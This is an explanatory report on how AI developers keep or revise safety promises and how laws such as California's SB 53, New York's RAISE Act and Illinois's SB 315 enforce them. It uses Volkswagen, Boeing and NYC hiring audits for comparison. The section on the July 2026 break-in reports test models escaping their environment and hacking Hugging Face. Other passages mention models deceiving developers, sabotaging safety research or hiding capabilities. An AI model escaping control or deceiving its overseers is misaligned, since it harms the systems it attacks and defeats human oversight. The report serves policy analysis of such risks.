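About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty, on top of an earlier settlement worth up to $14.7 billion. The FTC also sued the company over its "clean diesel" advertising, under the same deception law it later used against Workado.

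Volkswagen faced a precise emissions limit, a compulsory test and, eventually, enormous penalties, but it knew exactly what the test would look like. Road tests exposed the fraud because the software was not designed to pass them. An AI developer that trained its model on a regulator's published test questions could produce the same kind of misleading result, perhaps without meaning to. The nearest equivalent to a road test would be a test on tasks the developer hasn't seen.

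A single scandal can't show how often companies cheat on legal tests, and cases that nobody caught aren't in the record. But the Volkswagen case shows that enforcement could make a company tell the truth once outsiders had produced evidence. Volkswagen admitted the cheating because regulators could keep its next cars off the market, after more than a year of questions had failed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

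Boeing marketed the 737 MAX as flying so much like earlier 737s that pilots would not need expensive simulator training. To make it handle similarly, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down in response to a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the aircraft, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf.

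During development, Boeing extended MCAS to operate at lower speeds. The company later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA officials about this change. Those officials decided what training airline pilots would need. The airline pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. Faulty sensor readings activated it on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

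Regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX, and the FAA did not let it fly again for 20 months. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, and in return prosecutors deferred a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. Most of the money was compensation for airlines. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, or about 0.24% of Boeing's 2018 revenue. The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, far more than the penalty, but that loss came only after people had died. A jury acquitted the one pilot whom prosecutors charged.

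Excessive self-certification, which *Frontier AI Auditing* blames for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, can't be the whole explanation, because the FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees to help certify aircraft for decades while flying became much safer. Boeing's engineers also misjudged how quickly pilots would recognise and correct a false activation of MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, and a government engineer might have accepted the same assumption. But the FAA had less chance of catching the error when it depended on Boeing to tell it that the software had changed.

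Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the FAA's behalf, and requires manufacturers to disclose critical information about systems like MCAS. The law still lets the FAA delegate checks to these employees, because the agency had far too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner itself. AI regulators have even fewer experts relative to the companies they oversee, so they may have to make the same compromise.

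## How developers kept promises that had no legal force

Volkswagen and Boeing broke legal duties, and governments eventually punished both companies. Before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, most of AI developers' safety promises created no legal duty. A company that broke a promise risked bad publicity, and possibly a lawsuit for deceiving the public, but no regulator had the job of checking. The record of these promises therefore gives some idea of how well reputation and good intentions alone get developers to keep them.

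### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to have experts attack their models before release, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated content, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems. The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House set up no system for monitoring whether they did.

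For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the promises. They then searched what the 16 companies had themselves published by the end of 2024 for evidence on each indicator. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 76% of the 480 cases. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

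The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average for that commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract but 23% in its results, apparently because Palantir is among the companies with no evidence in the text but has full marks in the table of scores. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that satisfied any of the three indicators.

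A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Zeros for security are especially hard to interpret, because a company might reasonably keep its defences secret. Still, at least one company satisfied each security indicator, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

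The scores can also be too high. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some child sexual exploitation from being detected. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but many of them made no models that produce either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, still the highest average for any commitment.

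All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. This roughly fits the theory of voluntary disclosure, since companies have more reason to publish good news than to give officials access to possible bad news.

The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. The early signatories may have signed because they were already doing much of what they were committing to. Wang and colleagues think something like this is a more likely explanation than the two extra months. If so, even a high score is weak evidence that the promise changed anything. The researchers recommend that companies report on their actions six months after making a commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell what the companies would have done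 anyway.

### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

The next major promise was easier to check. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies agreed, among other things, to publish a framework for assessing and managing severe risks from their models. Four more signed later. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

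METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, showed soon after the deadline that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing of the kind, and still had not in December 2025. By summer 2026, two of them, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), still had no framework. There was no penalty for missing the deadline, and the fact that anyone could see who had missed it was evidently not enough to make every company keep its promise.

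Publishing a framework also doesn't commit a company to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%.

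Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. All scored below 25% for defining an acceptable level of risk in terms an outsider could check. A company can hardly break a promise this vague, so a good record of keeping it would not be very reassuring.

The scores cover only what companies wrote, not what they did. For example, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's test results, although it had promised in its framework to share such results. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

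### Grading nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their promises. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators, including safety tests, incidents, whistleblowing policies and lobbying. It used public documents and news reports, and sent a survey to the nine companies, five of which answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

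| Developer | Grade, summer 2026 | Score | Grade, winter 2025 | Framework promised at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Published |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Published |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | Published |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | Not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | Did not sign |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | Published |
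| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | Not published |

These grades don't measure how well companies kept their word. A company can lose marks without breaking a promise, for example by taking military work it never promised to refuse. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so a developer may get a lower grade partly because it disagrees with the institute. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and one expert was new to the panel, so small changes in grades since the previous edition may not mean much.

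Some individual findings are more informative than the grades. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but the experts marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it. OpenAI disclosed that its model had been in broad use inside the company for a period before outsiders finished testing it. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their outside testers, which the experts thought limited the testers' independence. The Gujarat trial was a response to a similar conflict of interest.

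The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims independently and has to assume their official reports are truthful. A developer that lied convincingly would therefore get a better grade in the institute's index than one that admitted the same problem. The index is most useful for comparing what companies say with the behaviour outsiders can see.

### Promises that developers took back

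A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. In September 2023, Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its framework for handling catastrophic risks. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

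Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The policy says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." An appendix contains commitments that apply only if Anthropic is confident other relevant developers are doing the same. The policy also introduces regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models and a published list of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments".

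Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is the problem of the two developers again, where the careful one loses its customers to the careless one. The argument is strongest if the danger comes mainly from the leading developer and Anthropic would be more careful in that position than its competitors.

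Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Tests were much less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped. And a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for more capable models, such as security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

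One of the index's reviewers argued that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If every developer may relax its standards when a competitor has weaker ones, a single careless company can lead all the others to lower theirs. The new commitments are also harder to check than the old one, because an outsider would have to know both whether Anthropic had adequate safeguards and whether it was confident about its competitors' safeguards.

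Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This fairly answers the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means that anyone who took the original policy as a firm promise to pause overestimated it.

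The policy affected what Anthropic did while following it was manageable. The company developed filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it activated the stricter safeguards that the policy required. It says the costs were reasonable. It also says that when it changed the policy, it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others raced ahead. So nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept its promise in that situation, but it chose not to remain bound by it. It explained that choice largely by pointing to the possible downsides of keeping the promise.

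xAI changed its framework with less explanation. The draft from February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances. In the August version, it no longer promised outside tests of safeguards and said only that it "may" notify the authorities. The draft had also contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. In between, in July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded the thresholds in the draft. That doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, and a draft is a weaker promise than a final policy. But the thresholds disappeared just when they would have mattered.

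Unlike the previous version, Google DeepMind's third framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. The new framework also replaced a fairly precise threshold for AI that speeds up AI research with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The earlier threshold had given doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. Stelling and colleagues note that a company may simplify its public documents while improving what it does internally, or may have learned that its first threshold was a poor one. They contrast both revisions with Anthropic's, which came with a long public explanation. Such an explanation helps readers judge whether a company had good reasons for a change, but it doesn't make the company's next promise more binding.

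According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and Meta have also weakened their commitments to pause. OpenAI, like Anthropic, has since endorsed the option of a verifiable pause that other well-funded developers, including those in China, would join at the same time. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said exactly what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

Smaller revisions are also frequent. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July 2026. Even if most of the changes were minor, a customer relying on a particular safeguard would have had to check five versions in under five months.

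### Whether voluntary promises were worth having

The best argument for voluntary promises is that governments can get them quickly. The first White House commitments came a year before the AI Act became law and more than two years before SB 53 took effect. Companies can also try different approaches and adjust them as they learn, which matters when nobody is sure how to test for a danger. And they can use the same approach in several countries without waiting for those countries to agree on a law.

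Voluntary practices can also show legislators what is feasible. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that these frameworks helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but GovAI also describes the frameworks as a foundation for these laws. Legislators probably could not have required companies to publish safety frameworks so soon if no company had written one.

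For the most part, though, legislators adopted the framework document but not the promise to pause. California can now fine a large developer that breaches its own framework, which gives developers a reason to keep their commitments but also to write weaker ones. The index found that frameworks became more complete as the legal deadlines approached, but that some still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Nobody has shown how much of either change the laws caused.

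Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. That seems right for promises to pause, which could make a company lose its position in the market. The largest American developers, at least, have a better record of publishing frameworks, labelling content and testing models. Voluntary promises seem to have worked reasonably well for developing and spreading practices that did little harm to a company's business, but they were a poor guarantee of what a company would do once safety threatened that business.

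These promises may still make the public trust a company more than it deserves. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. People hear about a promise when a company makes it, but evidence of whether the company kept it comes much later, if at all. The White House announced the first commitments in July 2023 as a step toward "safety, security, and trust", and the first comprehensive study of whether companies had kept them appeared two years later.

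## What developers did once AI laws took effect

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which regulates the use of AI in hiring. The law applies to employers, not AI developers, and concerns discrimination rather than catastrophes. But much like later laws on frontier models, it relies on published reports, outside audits and modest fines, and researchers and government auditors have already examined its results.

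### New York City's law on hiring software

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, which covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores or ranks job applicants. Each year, an employer that uses one must have an independent auditor compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

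For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues looked for these documents in October and November 2023. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites and job listings as a job seeker would, for up to half an hour per employer. They found audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted reports and 12 had posted notices.

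This doesn't prove that any employer broke the law, though it looks like widespread noncompliance. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats the same software's score as one of several equally weighted factors has no duties under the law. Outsiders can't see how recruiters use the score, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

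An employer with no audit report on its website may use no such software, may never have heard of the law, or may have had an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied but not the ones that didn't, because nobody knows how many the law covers. If 50 of the 391 employers used covered tools, the 18 reports would mean 36% complied. If 300 used them, only 6% did.

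The results that employers did publish were suspiciously good. Audit reports give "impact ratios", which compare the rate at which a tool selects one group with the rate for the most-selected group. As a rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it.

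Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a bad result doesn't breach it. But publishing a bad result could give a federal agency or a rejected applicant evidence against the employer, and Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may see breaking the city's law by not publishing as the smaller risk. As in Dye's account, an employer that stays silent can look the same as one with nothing to report.

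The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students also couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. This might explain some of the missing notices, but not the missing audit reports, which employers have to post publicly.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the line told one caller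 to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The department relied mainly on complaints, although job seekers can rarely tell when an employer has used a covered tool without disclosing it. It reviewed only 32 companies, all of which Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified as publishing audits, so it did not check employers that had stayed silent. Wright and colleagues thought the law did not let the department investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

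The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to study why it received so few complaints. Handling complaints better won't help much if hardly anyone knows when to complain.

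### What SB 53 requires of developers

California made it much harder for a company to decide that the state's AI law doesn't apply to it. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies qualify. Outsiders may have to guess how much computing power a developer used, but the law's coverage doesn't depend on how anyone uses the model.

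The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

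A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks of using models internally. Whenever it releases a new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including their results and how much outsiders took part. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services separate summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

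SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large frontier developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. This should reassure an honest company whose forecast turns out wrong. But the state could have trouble proving that an over-optimistic claim was unreasonable when nobody agrees on how to test for the danger.

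Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The public can't obtain the reports under California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without companies' names, so customers still won't be able to use the reports to compare developers.

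A developer can't retaliate against employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But these rules protect only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

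An engineer on another team could still rely on California's general whistleblower law when reporting a breach of SB 53, but might have less protection when reporting a danger that broke no law. SB 53 also offers no reward for reporting, although rewards are probably one reason employees exposed so many of the frauds in American health care.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones have duties but face no stated fine for breaching them. The law doesn't require outside audits or give any official a specific power to inspect a model.

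Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists provisions that SB 53 left out, including annual independent audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models completely. SB 1047 would also have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that needed $500 million of computing, the first penalty could have reached $50 million, 50 times the maximum under SB 53.

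### When a company's own policy becomes a legal duty

Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, even if it misled nobody. The attorney general only needs to show that the company didn't do something it had committed to, not that a model was dangerous. This lets the state enforce technical standards that its own staff might not have been able to write.

SB 53's weakness is that developers choose their own standards. Suppose one developer's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every model before release, while a competitor's says that it "may use outside laboratories where appropriate". If both release a model without an outside test, only the first has broken the law. The law requires both to describe their approach to outside testing, but sets no minimum. A developer can also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the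 new version and a justification within 30 days.

The fine alone is a rather weak reason either to promise less or to keep an expensive promise, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Companies may worry more about the publicity, or about customers and investors using an official finding in their own lawsuits. Those worries give a company's lawyers a reason to choose cautious wording.

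It is hard to tell how much SB 53 has led developers to weaken their safety commitments. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause less than two months after the law took effect, but it gave competition as its main reason, and other companies had weakened their frameworks before the law applied. To isolate the law's effect, researchers would need to know what each company would have written without it.

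The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. If California had written specific test requirements into SB 53 in 2025, some would probably be out of date already. Developers can update their own frameworks much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But this flexibility helps only if the frameworks contain something firm enough to enforce. Brookings asks whether the transparency reports will be informative or become boilerplate.

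### Two complaints about OpenAI

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards required by OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under the framework. The framework requires special safeguards for such models to stop them from behaving deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do.

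OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. In its view, the framework requires the safeguards only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Its indirect tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, though it said it had no definitive way to measure this.

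A court deciding whether OpenAI broke the law would first have to work out what the framework required when the model was released. The general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group, read the relevant documents and didn't find them ambiguous. A clarification published with the model is weak evidence of what the company had promised beforehand. If courts let developers resolve ambiguities in their own favour, developers will have a reason to write ambiguous frameworks.

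If OpenAI's reading is right, the court would still have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the new model as able to take on "long-running tasks", but adds that users can steer it as it works. This evidence doesn't settle the question, because there is no agreed test for the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant.

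The Midas Project's second complaint, in September, is easier to check. Nolan and Forlini (2026) explain in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, which they describe as the policy document SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI says it will assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It says it will assign the model to one of three tiers for each risk, and the tier determines which safeguards OpenAI applies.

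OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards mentions the tiers. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times this year.

OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating, "critical", for cybersecurity. It called that framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control, so at least one of the four promised assessments is missing.

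Anyone can search a system card for a risk tier, even without knowing how autonomous the model is. If OpenAI assigned the tiers but didn't publish them, it would have to explain why, because SB 53 requires it to summarize the results of assessments made under the framework. If it never assigned them, it would have to explain why it wasn't following its own document. It could argue that the Preparedness Framework is the one that counts legally, or that the two frameworks' ratings are equivalent. The second argument seems reasonable for cyberattacks but much weaker for loss of control.

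California could prevent this kind of dispute by requiring each developer to state which document is its framework under SB 53. Otherwise, a company with two overlapping policies can publicise the stricter one and follow whichever is more convenient. The overlap between OpenAI's policies can cause confusion even if the company didn't intend to do this.

Both complaints are allegations by an advocacy group, not official findings. In February, the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. Other developers therefore couldn't tell whether the state disagreed with the Midas Project's complaint or hadn't looked into it. American paper mills polluted less after a neighbouring mill was fined, but only because they could see that the regulator had acted.

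Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called SB 53's requirements a low "floor", since a company can adopt almost any safety plan as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. But before the law took effect, OpenAI could have answered complaints about its safety framework by saying that the framework was voluntary. In 2026 it claimed to have complied with the law, and critics could test that claim against documents the law required it to publish.

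### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two models were involved and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) said that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated in the attack on Hugging Face. Both counts can be true, because a company can run many copies of one model at once.

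OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but SB 53 apparently did not require it to. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The table compares the incident with the four kinds of critical safety incident in the statute.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The July break-in |
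|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, causing death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No reported harm near the threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour | The closest match, but only if every part of the definition applies |

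The main obstacle was how much harm the incident caused, not that the models were unreleased. SB 53 requires incident reports to state whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, so the legislature clearly expected some reports about internal systems. But a model partway through training may not yet have used enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or under evaluation. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes its statement that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". Constantin reports that developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's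 development.

This would extend the law to incidents like the July break-in even if nobody was hurt. The definition is still narrow. For example, it might not cover a model shutting down a hospital's computers without exposing any confidential information.

OpenAI may benefit from a disclosure rule that also binds its competitors. It has already faced the embarrassment of disclosing a serious incident, and a common duty would make it harder for others to stay quiet about theirs. The public would benefit from the same disclosures, so OpenAI's interest isn't a reason to reject the proposal. Anthropic and Meta came forward without a legal duty, which suggests that one company's disclosure can encourage others. But nobody outside the industry knows how many incidents companies have not disclosed.

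Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047, according to Pho. That bill would have required developers to have safety protocols and cybersecurity protections in place before they began training a model. It is impossible to know whether those requirements would have prevented the break-in.

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), presents SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. Regulating too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. Under SB 53, companies design their own safeguards and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies are responsible for checking their claims. Singer and colleagues call this a "critical first step" and say California still needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious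 incidents.

The July break-in supports the report's point about incidents. SB 53 was intended to inform the government about AI risks, but it didn't require the break-in to be reported, even though the event led OpenAI itself to ask for stricter rules. The law also does much more to make companies disclose information than to check it, because it doesn't require audits. Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group works at OpenAI.

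### What New York and Illinois added

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, down from $10 million in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, which also allowed $30 million for later violations. California's penalties are also much smaller than those its legislature first approved.

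MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in Illinois's SB 315 as nearly identical to those in California's and New York's laws. The main difference is that Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires audits, and that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

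Davis Wright Tremaine also thinks Illinois protects whistleblowers better than California does, but the three requirements the firm cites are already in California's SB 53: an anonymous internal reporting process, monthly updates for the employee who made the report, and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. On these points, Illinois mostly matches California.

Audits could help with disputes such as the one over OpenAI's risk tiers, because an auditor could ask whether the company had assigned the tiers and, if so, ask to see them. But Local Law 144 also required independent audits, and the Comptroller's staff found potential problems with the audits' quality and the auditors' independence. Illinois will need someone to check the auditors' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, or a developer could satisfy the law with an audit from which the public learns very little.

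The strictest reporting deadline may become the norm, because a developer that has already reported an incident to New York within 72 hours gains little by waiting another 12 days to tell California. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the state laws could effectively become a national standard. According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed this possibility, calling it "reverse federalism".

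### Whether federal law will replace state law

The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. In December 2025, President Trump warned states not to regulate AI. Six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026). KPMG warns that some state laws could face challenges under Trump's Executive Order 14365. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so opponents would have to persuade the courts to strike it down or Congress to override it.

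Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. As of 4 December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counted three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

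Newsweek reported in December that another discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, displace state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The draft has supporters in both parties, but nobody had formally introduced it at the time of the report.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal AI law would help consumers and industry only if it replaced state laws. Londono also argues that American experience with other digital technologies shows that rules that differ from state to state are costly and confusing. A developer that had to run 50 different sets of safety tests would waste effort it could spend making its models safer.

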